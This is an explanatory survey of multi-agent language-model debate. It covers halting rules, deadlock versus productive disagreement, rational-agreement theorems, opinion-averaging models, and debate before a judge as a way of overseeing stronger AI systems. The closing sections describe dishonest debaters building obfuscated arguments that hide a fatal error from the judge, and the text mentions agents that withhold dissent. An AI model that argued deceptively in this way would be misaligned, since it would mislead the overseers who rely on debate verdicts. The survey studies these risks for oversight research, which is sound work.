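# Telling productive disagreement from deadlock when AI agents debate

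## What it means for debating AI agents to be stuck

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting better answers out of language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A developer gives the same question to several agents (copies of one model, or different models, each running with its own instructions), shows each agent what the others wrote, and lets them criticise and revise. Every exchange costs money and takes time, so an overseer, which can be a person or a program, watches the debate and decides whether to continue it, end it or pass it to someone else. This is hard because a disagreement that is about to correct a mistake can look exactly like one that will make no further progress.

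### Three set-ups

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, asked several copies of ChatGPT the same question separately, then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated answer. A round is one such turn, in which every agent sees the others' last messages and replies. Most of their experiments used three agents and two rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) formalizes the same procedure and ends it with a majority vote, in which the group's answer is the one most agents give after the last round.

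On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67% right, three agents that voted without talking got 69%, and three agents that debated got 82%. On grade-school word problems, debate beat voting by only 85% to 81%, which is within the margin of error for a hundred questions. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, so the percentages are dated. Two other findings bear on when to stop a debate. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose with extra rounds up to about four, then levelled off. The wording of the prompt also affected how long the agents held out. They agreed quickly when the prompt asked for an answer "based off" the others' opinions. Calling those opinions "additional advice" made the agents more "stubborn", and the debates ran longer and ended in better answers.

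In an older proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two agents each state an answer and then argue before a human judge, each trying to win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge leans back to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels ready to decide, since that could have happened after Bob's first turn and again after Alice's objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this judge-mediated debate from the kind in which agents share answers and then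 vote among themselves. In experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges improved, while weaker language models acting as judges mostly showed no comparable improvement and sometimes got worse.

In a critique loop, one agent writes, another finds fault, and the work goes back to the first. *Self-Refine* (2023) used a single model in both roles and repeated the cycle until it reached a set number of passes or the model's own feedback included a stop signal. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes the two-agent version as one of three patterns that cover most agent systems in production, and recommends it where an evaluator can apply clear, measurable criteria.

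Each of these arrangements needs a halting rule, a stated condition for ending the debate or loop. The usual rule is a fixed number of rounds, although *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) points out that agents converge in the first round on easy questions and may still differ after the fifth on hard ones. Another, consensus stopping, ends the debate as soon as all agents give the same answer. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) combines the two rules. Its two agent teams, which work on optimisation problems, debate only while their solutions differ, up to a maximum number of rounds.

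### One question, four endings

Suppose three agents answer a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. Each group of letters gives the answers of agents 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Opening answers | After round 1 | After round 2 | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B B | B B B | (ended) | Correct agreement |
| A A B | A A A | (ended) | Wrong consensus |
| A A B | A A B | A A B | Standing disagreement |
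| A B A | B A A | A B A | Answer exchange |

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the last two patterns for pairs of agents, calling AB, AB, AB "persistent deadlock" and AB, BA, AB "answer exchange". After two consecutive repeats of either, its system ends the pair's debate and hands the question to fresh agents, which is one form of escalation. But the first pattern shows only standing disagreement, meaning that the agents keep different answers from one round to the next. Calling it a deadlock adds a prediction that further rounds would not resolve the difference for the better.

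The overseer doesn't know the correct answer and so can't tell the first two rows of the table apart. In both, the agents split two to one, and the agent in the minority joins the majority after one round. If the correct answer had been A, the second row would be the success instead of the first.

In the third row, knowing the correct answer would not be enough to decide whether to continue, because the same letters up to round 2 could lead to different outcomes. Agent 3's last message may point to an error that agent 1 has not yet addressed, in which case a third round yields BAB and the vote changes to the right answer. All three agents may instead have been repeating their opening paragraphs, in which case a third round yields AAB again. Or agent 3 may give in, perhaps without being convinced, and the third round yields AAA. (An agent that states the majority's answer but gives a different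 one when asked privately is withholding dissent.) The debate is worth continuing only in the first case.

Real debates can be just as misleading. In one example from Du and colleagues, two agents count the gems in a treasure chest and first answer 225 and 595. After seeing the other's working, the first agent changes its answer to 560, which is still wrong. An overseer who checked at that point would see the agents still disagreeing, but the debate settles on 595, the correct total, in the next round. Du and colleagues also found debates in which every agent was wrong at first but the group reached the right answer, and others in which the agents converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

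### What another round is worth

A useful definition therefore has to look forward. Disagreement is productive when another round can be expected to improve the decision by more than the round costs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TUMIX*, built a system of fifteen agents that use different tools and revise their answers after reading one another's. They write the expected gain from another round as

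$$\Delta_r = \mathbb{E}[A_{r+1} - A_r \mid \text{signals up to round } r]$$

where $A_r$ is the accuracy reached after round $r$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen next, given what the overseer has seen so far. The overseer should stop at the first round where $\Delta_r$ is no larger than the cost of another round, converted into units of accuracy.

Suppose, using invented numbers based on past debates like the AAB one, that the next round has a 10% chance of turning a wrong majority into a right one and a 4% chance of turning a right majority into a wrong one. The expected gain in the chance of a right majority is six percentage points. Any other outcome, including agent 3 giving in, adds nothing because the result of the vote stays the same.

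*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) values a further computation by how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus a penalty for the computation itself. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the matching stopping rule, which is to stop and act when no computation has positive value. Hay and colleagues warn that a rule that looks only one step ahead tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one step. They also proved that such a rule never continues when the best policy would stop. If five agents are split AAAAB, a round that persuades one agent to switch to B leaves the majority at A and so has no value by itself, but the next round might flip the vote. The value of a round therefore has to include the later rounds it makes possible.

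The overseer can't observe the gain from another round, because it is the difference between the decision with that round and the decision without it, and a live debate produces only one of the two. Experimenters can get closer by recording whole runs and replaying them. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, ran a Writer and a Critic for six rounds on each of 60 test questions, then checked which draft each halting rule would have returned. Choosing the best draft in hindsight gave an average quality score of 0.785 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.670 for the last draft and 0.700 for the first. No signal available during the run identified the best draft. Part of the hindsight advantage is probably noise, since a small language model did the scoring, and the highest of six noisy scores beats their average even when all six drafts are equally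 good.

A second counterfactual is whether agents that changed their answers would have done so without debate. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that one round of debate raised the share of unanimous panels from 39.5% to 95.2%. A reflection control, in which agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's output, reproduced about 80% of that increase on a matched set of questions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which also compared debate with reflection, found limited gains in accuracy and more wrong consensus. Convergence alone is therefore poor evidence that the agents' arguments had any effect.

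So whether a debate is stuck can only be estimated from signs. Chen and colleagues suggest rising agreement, the vote margin between the top answers, and entropy, which measures how evenly the agents are spread over different answers. At AAB the margin is one vote; at AAA it is three, and the entropy is zero. The first two rows of the table have the same values for all three signs, so the signs are informative only alongside a record of how earlier debates with the same values turned out. Their own system asks a language model whether to stop. It nearly matched the best accuracy at 49% of the cost, but only with a minimum of two rounds, because the model was overconfident and otherwise tended to stop too soon.

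### Movement and progress

Agents' answers can change (movement) without the decision improving (progress). In the fourth row of the table, two agents change their answers in every round, but the majority stays at A.

Standing disagreement resembles what computing calls a deadlock, in which each process waits for another and none can proceed. Answer exchange resembles a livelock, in which processes keep changing state in response to one another but make no progress. An operating system can detect a deadlock by checking which process holds which resource, but a debate has no comparable record to check.

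Critique loops are prone to changing a draft without improving it. Anthropic warns of expensive loops in which the evaluator keeps finding minor issues and the generator keeps tweaking, long after quality has levelled off. In one run that Shrivastava recorded, the question was whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera, and the correct answer was no. Over four rounds the draft grew from 16 words to 162, while its quality score went from 0.54 to 0.62, 0.64 and back to 0.62. By the fourth round the draft's meaning had almost stopped changing, which a program can measure with little computation, but this stability was not evidence of improvement. Across the 60 test questions, the first draft scored at least as well as the last.

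A debate can also make progress when neither debater changes its answer. When Alice and Bob debate before a judge, they are in standing disagreement by design, and only the judge's opinion changes, from Bali to Alaska and back to Bali. On a scoresheet, this would look like answer exchange. But each change rests on a fact the judge had not considered before, so an overseer who reads only the answers will miss the progress.

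### Stopping too late and stopping too early

An overseer who stops a debate too late pays for rounds that change nothing and can lose a correct answer that the group already had. Liu and colleagues tested one Llama model on six benchmarks. Debate in the style of Du and colleagues used 7,413 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) per question, against 580 for a single step-by-step answer, and raised average accuracy from 76.5% to 77.7%. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the share of questions that at least one of the fifteen agents had right fell steadily over the rounds. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average accuracy rose from the first round to the second and then declined.

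An overseer who stops a debate too early can cut off a dissenter who is right. If the AAB debate ends before anyone answers agent 3's objection, the vote returns A even if agent 3 is right. Letting agents talk until they agree does not solve this. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that in two-agent debates on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, about 10% of cases that started in "positive disagreement", with a correct answer already given, never reached agreement on that answer.

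Which of the two errors is worse depends on what the decision is worth. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) worked this out in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* for a loop in which a model revises code based on its test score. One pass cost between $0.0025 and $0.01, depending on the model, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four of ten passes. Under their assumptions, the best policy is to accept the code once its score passes a single threshold and otherwise revise it. The threshold rises with the value placed on quality, so a more valuable result justifies more revision.

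By the same arithmetic, the invented six-point gain justifies a one-cent round only when a right answer is worth more than about 17 cents. The overseer should therefore stop if the debate is over a quiz question worth ten cents. In a safety review where a wrong approval would cost $100,000, the same gain is worth $6,000, so the price of the round hardly matters.

In the safety review, the important question is whether another round has a positive expected gain. The loop that Hammar and colleagues studied always keeps the best version so far, so an extra pass can waste money but cannot lower the score. A debate that ends with a vote after the last round lacks this protection. If another round is more likely to silence a correct dissenter than to convert a wrong majority, its expected gain is negative, and higher stakes make the expected loss larger. The overseer then does better to escalate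 the case while the dissent is still on the record.

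## Theory: when honest reasoners should stop disagreeing

Economists studied a version of the overseer's problem long before language models existed, and found that two perfectly rational people cannot disagree forever. AI agents are not perfectly rational, but the proofs show which conditions a debate must meet for its outcome to be informative. A second group of theoretical models instead assumes agents that simply move towards one another's answers, which is closer to how language models often behave in debates.

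### Ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior (the probabilities it assigns before seeing evidence) and updates it into a posterior (the probabilities afterwards). Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even when they have quite different information. Applying it to a conversation also requires honesty, because a stated opinion becomes common knowledge only if the speaker reports it truthfully and the listener trusts the report.

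Suppose a program has one bug, equally likely to be in any of four modules. Modules 1 and 4 handle payments, and two agents, Carol and Dave, are estimating the probability that the bug affects payments. Carol's test shows whether the bug is in modules 1–2 or in modules 3–4. Dave's test shows only whether it is in module 4. Each knows which test the other ran, but not the result. The bug is in module 1, so Carol has narrowed it to modules 1–2, and Dave has narrowed it to modules 1–3.

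1. Carol says 1/2. Dave learns nothing, because she would say 1/2 whichever result she had.
2. Dave says 1/3. With the bug in module 4 he would have said 1, so Carol can rule that module out. Her own test had already done so, and her estimate stays at 1/2.
3. Carol says 1/2 again. If her test had pointed to modules 3 and 4, she would now know that the bug was in module 3 and would say 0. Dave therefore rules out module 3 and moves to 1/2.

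Carol's second message repeats her first exactly, yet it ends the disagreement. An overseer who stopped the exchange because Carol had nothing new to say would have stopped it one message too soon.

### How long agreement can take

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that, with finite information, this kind of exchange always ends in agreement after a finite number of steps. But they showed that for any number *n* there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting opinions for *n* − 1 steps and agree only at step *n*. Any fixed limit on repetition, including the limit of two consecutive repeats that Liu and colleagues used, can therefore stop an exchange that would have ended in agreement.

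Four decades later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that almost any finite transcript could be the start of a conversation between two rational agents. In one of their examples, the speakers alternate 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4 before the second speaker moves to 3/4. As with Carol, each repetition rules out cases in which the speaker would have become certain. In another example, both agents say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. A rule that stops debate at consensus would have ended that conversation at 1/4. The only exception to their result is that if one agent states a probability of 0 or 1, which amounts to claiming a proof, the other must agree at once.

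These cases are contrived, and Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how many messages are enough in general. Two agents with a common prior take turns stating their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1. After at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

messages they reach a point where the probability that their estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is no greater than $\delta$. To come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, they need at most 64 messages. To come within 0.1 with probability 90%, they need at most 1,000. The bound does not depend on how much each agent knows.

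The proof tracks the average squared estimate under the prior. When a listener updates on a speaker's estimate, the listener's average square exceeds the speaker's by the average squared gap between their estimates. So while the agents differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, each message raises the average square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, their average square can't exceed 1, so increases this large must eventually stop.

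For *N* agents who all see one another's messages, the number grows roughly in proportion to *N*. A typical AI debate, with three agents and two rounds, produces nine messages including the opening answers, far fewer than the guarantee requires. But the guarantee covers the worst case. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that for almost every assignment of probabilities, a single step is enough, because an exact probability then reveals the evidence behind it. Agents that give only a multiple-choice letter reveal much less of their evidence.

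### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two agents each see a different one of two fair coin flips and estimate the probability that the flips match. Each agent says 1/2 whatever it saw, so they agree from the start, and exchanging estimates any number of times would change nothing. If they told each other what they saw, they would both know the answer.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* describes such cases as rare, but an overseer would like to know when they can be ruled out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition, called rectangle substitutes, under which agents that agree are also accurate, meaning close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their evidence. Roughly, the condition is that each agent's evidence is worth less once the other's is known. The coins violate it because each flip is useless alone but decisive together with the other. The condition also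 makes agreement stable. Without it, as Aaronson points out, two agents can nearly agree for many steps and then disagree violently. Unanimous answers are therefore a weak reason to stop if the agents have exchanged only answers and still hold different evidence.

### Disagreement that an ideal reasoner could not foresee

Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that when two agents share a common prior, neither can publicly predict whether the other's future estimate will be above or below its own. Aaronson gives an example. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. If both are ideal reasoners, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. Most people in Alice's place would expect him to move only a little, perhaps to 15%.

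The same argument applies to an agent's own future opinion, whose expected value always equals its present opinion. If the dissenter in an AAB debate could foresee becoming less confident after the next round, it should already be less confident now. The overseer can check past debates for such predictable shifts. Movement towards the majority is unsurprising in the first round, when the agents first see one another's answers. But if dissenters kept drifting towards the majority in later rounds, when nobody had offered a new argument, something other than evidence was probably moving them.

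### What a lasting disagreement reveals

Perfectly rational agents can have a short standoff. A standoff that continues well past Aaronson's bound is strong evidence that at least one assumption has failed, but it does not show which one.

The agents may have different priors, as models from different companies plausibly do. They may not be honest, for instance because a developer has told each to defend a position. They may also distrust one another's reasoning. Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* attributes typical human disagreement to random influences on belief and to each person's prior belief that they reason better than others.

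Disagreement might also come from limited computing power. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considered agents that want to be Bayesians with a common prior but cannot do all the calculations. If their estimates pass simple consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a question only if they also agree to disagree about an average error, which does not depend on the facts of the case. Their dispute is then about who makes more mistakes, and more facts about the case will not settle it.

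Copies of one model that receive the same question and instructions come close to this situation. They have no private evidence, and their answers differ because the model generates text partly at random. Dave learned a hidden fact from Carol's persistence, but a copy can't learn one this way because the other copy has none to reveal. It can still learn from steps in the other's reasoning that it can check.

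Any of these failures could produce the same transcript, AAB repeated many times, but they call for different responses. If the agents have unshared evidence, the overseer should ask for it and continue the debate. If they have different priors, more rounds may leave them just as far apart, so escalation makes more sense. If an agent is following an instruction to defend B, its persistence is not evidence for or against B.

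### Agents that average

The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) proposed a much simpler picture, in which each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including its own:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is agent *i*'s opinion after round *t*, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to agent *j*. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later extended the model so that each agent also keeps some weight on its opening opinion. In bounded-confidence models, agents ignore opinions too far from their own.

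In an example AAB debate, the three agents give B probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90, and each answers B if its probability is above one half. In DeGroot's model, each agent moves to a weighted average of all three opinions, with weight 1/2 on its own and 1/4 on each of the others, so agent 1 moves to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.325. In the anchored version below, each agent moves to the midpoint between that average and its opening opinion. In the bounded-confidence version, each agent averages equally over all opinions within 0.3 of its own.

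| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.325, 0.350, 0.525 | 0.381, 0.388, 0.431 | 0.400, 0.400, 0.400 |
| Averaging with an anchor | 0.213, 0.275, 0.713 | 0.227, 0.284, 0.689 | 0.229, 0.286, 0.686 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.150, 0.150, 0.900 | 0.150, 0.150, 0.900 | 0.150, 0.150, 0.900 |

After round 1 the answers are AAB in all three models. With plain averaging they become AAA in the next round, and in the other two models they remain AAB forever. An overseer who sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart after one round, but one who also asks for probabilities has a better chance. The gap between agents 1 and 3 falls from 0.80 to 0.20 to 0.05 with plain averaging, while with an anchor it falls from 0.80 to 0.50 to 0.46 and stays there.

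Where the group converges depends on the agents' opening opinions and who listens to whom, not on which answer is correct. Plain averaging ends at 0.40, the mean of the opening opinions, so if B is right, the only agent that started out correct ends up wrong. If agent 3 never moves while the other two keep averaging, both cross one half after three rounds and end up at 0.90, whether or not agent 3 is right.

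### Why debate alone may not raise accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) applied a related model to language models. Each agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent picks its answer at random, and the probability of each answer is its colour's share of the balls. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own.

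Suppose three identical agents each start with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one. Each has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so the expected number of correct answers is 1.8. After one round, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer is

$$\frac{3+1.8}{5+3}=0.6,$$

which is exactly where it started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. An individual debate can still go either way. If all three agents happen to answer correctly, the belief rises to 6/8, and if all three are wrong it falls to 3/8. But over many debates, the gains and losses cancel out.

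The proof's one condition is that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, itself included. Identical agents that all see one another's answers satisfy this condition, but it may fail for three agents in a line, where the two at the ends see only the one in the middle.

The theorem concerns the average agent, but the overseer cares about the group's decision. In the example, a majority vote on the opening answers is correct 64.8% of the time. One round of debate leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged but lowers the vote's to 64.2%. Voting works because independent errors tend to cancel, and the agents' errors become less independent once they have updated on the same answers. If each agent starts with a 40% chance of being right, debate instead raises the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.8%. So even where the theorem holds exactly, a round of debate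 makes the vote slightly less accurate if the group is usually right and slightly more accurate if it is usually wrong.

Choi and colleagues also ran debates among five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote on the opening answers averaged 76.9%, two rounds of debate averaged 73.8%, and five rounds averaged 70.5%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.3% and 67.6%. Debate scored higher than voting on some benchmarks, including professional medicine with Qwen (80.5% against 79.4%). On four benchmarks with GPT-4, voting and debate scored within about 1.5 points of each other.

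This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues, who found that debate beat voting. The difference may be partly due to how a program extracts the agents' answers. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier extraction method on grade-school word problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67%. When they told the agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, so that the program missed fewer correct answers, voting scored 94% and debate 89%.

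Their evidence for the martingale itself is mixed. The average agent's accuracy stayed nearly flat on most benchmarks. On a sentence-completion test, Qwen went from 79.0% after the first round to 78.7% after the fifth. But on formal logic, accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. The curves also leave out any change during the first round, because they begin after it. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic problems right, while the average agent in a debate got 54% after one round. If the single agent's score is a fair estimate of the accuracy of the opening answers, the first round sharply lowered accuracy on arithmetic, and the flat curve that follows doesn't show the drop.

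Debate improves accuracy if something favours correct answers. In one variant, Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was correct, which raised the group's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. That requires an answer key, but another variant, in which agents copy the previous majority 30% of the time, does not. It averaged 75.8% after five rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but still below a simple vote.

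### What the urn leaves out

An agent in the urn model counts answers without reading the arguments, so a valid proof and a confident mistake carry the same weight. Several later papers change this assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by the agent's confidence, and proves that the expected belief in the correct answer rises if confidence is positively correlated with correctness. In the example above, if each correct answer adds 1.2 balls and each wrong one adds 0.8, the expected belief after one round rises from 0.60 to 0.63. If the agents are more confident when wrong, and the weights are swapped, it falls to 0.57. The paper also finds that a more diverse set of opening answers improves the starting point but does not make further rounds more useful.

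*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for each agent's private critique of what the others wrote, and trains agents so that this critique tends to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) breaks the symmetry differently, by having a single leader revise its answer in response to critiques from supporting agents. Both proofs of improvement assume that the extra influence favours the right answer on average.

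The theorem may not apply to open-ended work. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that creative tasks have no fixed list of answers to count and that a judge scores quality on a continuous scale. Debate could therefore improve creative work, but these differences are not evidence that it does.

### A theorem that debate beats voting

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from Choi and colleagues in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Their agents act as judges, for example by deciding which of two answers is better. The paper offers a proof that debate is more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' opening judgments.

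The difference lies in how agents respond to one another. In the model of Hu and colleagues, every question has a correct interpretation, which they call the true concept, and agents who adopt it are more likely to answer correctly. When an agent reads a message, it asks how likely that message would be under each interpretation. For the true concept $\theta^*$ and a rival $\theta'$, the odds after reading messages $z_1,\dots,z_n$ about the question $x$ are

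$$\frac{P(\theta^*\mid x,z)}{P(\theta'\mid x,z)}=\frac{P(x\mid\theta^*)\,P(\theta^*)}{P(x\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}\times\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P(z_j\mid\theta^*)}{P(z_j\mid\theta')}.$$

The conclusion that accuracy rises in every round rests on four assumptions: the question itself favours the true concept, no agent has ruled that concept out, the agents' messages are independent once the concept is fixed, and at least one opening message fits the true concept better than it fits any rival concept.

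That conclusion does not follow, because one message that favours the truth can be outweighed by others that favour the rival. In an AAB debate where B is correct, suppose agent 3's message is three times as likely under the true concept as under the rival, while the messages from agents 1 and 2 are each half as likely. The product is 3 × ½ × ½ = ¾, so reading all three messages moves an agent away from the truth. The independence assumption is also hard to defend after the first round, because by then the agents are responding to one another's messages.

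A separate weakness in the comparison with voting is that the proof assumes the opening vote is no more accurate than the average agent, apart from a discrepancy that becomes negligible in large groups. But voting is useful because it can be much more accurate than the average voter. Seven independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 71% of the time, and the advantage grows with group size.

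The experiments in the same paper give a direct test. Hu and colleagues used seven copies of each model and up to ten rounds. On BIG-Bench, where the task was to judge whether statements about sports were plausible, the accuracies were:

| Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 69.8% | 70.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74.4% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% | 81.8% | 74.0% |
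| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 81.7% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

For Qwen and Llama, debate did worse than the vote and even a single answer, although the theorem predicts it should beat both. At least one assumption must have failed for those models, or the faulty step in the proof mattered. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to simple tasks, where debate adds little because most agents already agree, but that could explain only a tie, not a loss of almost eight points.

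Across all six benchmarks, debate beat voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, lost in six and tied in one. Only Llama's loss on BIG-Bench was larger than the two printed margins of error combined, though that is a strict standard because both methods answered the same questions. Gemini, probably the strongest model tested, improved with debate on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. This pattern would be expected if stronger models are better at recognising a correct argument, but a single model is weak evidence.

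The two theories therefore disagree about something an overseer can measure. On past questions with known answers, the overseer can count how many agents switched from wrong to right in each round and how many from right to wrong. The comparison should use the numbers of agents, because percentages can be misleading. Suppose 60 of 100 agents start with the right answer, and a round of debate corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 20% of the right ones. The percentages make the round look productive, but 12 agents switched in each direction, so average accuracy is still 60%.

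## Theory: how long a debate before a judge must run

The models in the previous section describe agents whose opinions respond to one another, but two debaters arguing before a judge are not supposed to give way. Irving and colleagues proposed this kind of debate, with a fixed limit on the number of turns, as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers would use the judge's verdicts to train the debaters, which could then answer questions without debating. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

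A debater who changes its answer loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, hears Bob's case for Bali and switches to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Because the answers stay fixed, the overseer in these protocols has to judge progress by how far the dispute has narrowed. Each round shrinks the part of the question in dispute until the judge can check what remains.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

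Irving and colleagues illustrate narrowing with the task of counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 64. The answer is 18, but Alice says 19. In each round she splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong.

| Round | Disputed range | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
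| 1 | 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–64 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 57–64 |
| 4 | 57–64 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 57–60 |
| 5 | 57–60 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 57–58 |
| 6 | 57–58 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 57 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 57 is prime. So far the judge has only had to check that each pair of counts adds up to the previous total. Now the judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had started with the true count and stayed honest, her count for every half would have been correct and Bob could not have won.

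The debate takes six rounds because 64 can be halved six times. The length depends only on the size of the range, so everyone knows it before the debate starts. A range of a million numbers takes 20 rounds, and a range of a billion takes 30. Stopping early would waste the rounds already run. After round 3, the judge knows the dispute is about the numbers from 57 to 64 but has no more reason than before to believe either side. An overseer who looked only one round ahead would see no value in any round except the last. This is an extreme case of the problem Hay and colleagues described, in which a short-sighted rule stops too soon.

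### What the PSPACE theorem guarantees

Irving and colleagues generalised the example using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. (Moderate means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) For every problem in PSPACE, they showed, there is a fast judge and a moderate number of turns for which perfect play leads to the right answer. Alice wins if

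$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$$

Alice can win a debate on question $q$ if she has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has a further statement $x_2$, and so on, until the judge $H$ accepts her answer. A judge who hears only one statement can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them. Longer debates can settle questions that, as far as anyone knows, shorter ones cannot. A turn limit that doesn't grow with the size of the question therefore restricts what a debate can decide.

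Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". Perfect play may require unlimited computing power, which no real debater has, and the theorem assumes a judge who applies the rules without error. Training might also fail to find the winning strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards and learn only from verdicts. In some of its examples, opposed debaters never learn to answer correctly, although cooperating debaters would learn after a fixed number of mistakes. If the best learner makes *d* mistakes under a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can, in the worst cases, lead to a number of mistakes roughly proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each example, the number of mistakes stays close to *k* when *k* is large.

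A long debate need not take much of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob either accepts the computation or points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the step's two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, this takes at most

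$$\log_2(s)+3$$

bits, or 23 bits for a million steps. No protocol can do much better, because a judge must read at least about $\log_2 n$ bits whenever the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. That is too optimistic as a general guarantee, since the formula gives about 43 bits for a computation of a trillion steps, but 43 bits is still very little reading. The debaters have unlimited computing power in this model, and they may have to write a transcript as long as the whole computation. Extra length therefore costs the debaters far more than it costs the judge.

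### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the argument about primes because he could count them himself and always knew which half was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when a debater can't tell which part is wrong. In tests with human debaters and judges on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which the paper calls an obfuscated argument.

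Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step is correct, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step fails. (Let 100 stand for a number too large for anyone to check in full.)

1. Bob objects that there is an error somewhere. When the judge asks where, the best he can honestly say is that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one.
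2. The debaters narrow the dispute by halves, as they did with the primes. Bob has to guess which half contains the error, so he has about a 50% chance of being right each time.
3. After seven rounds a single step remains. In about 99 debates out of 100 it is a correct step, and the judge finds nothing wrong with it.

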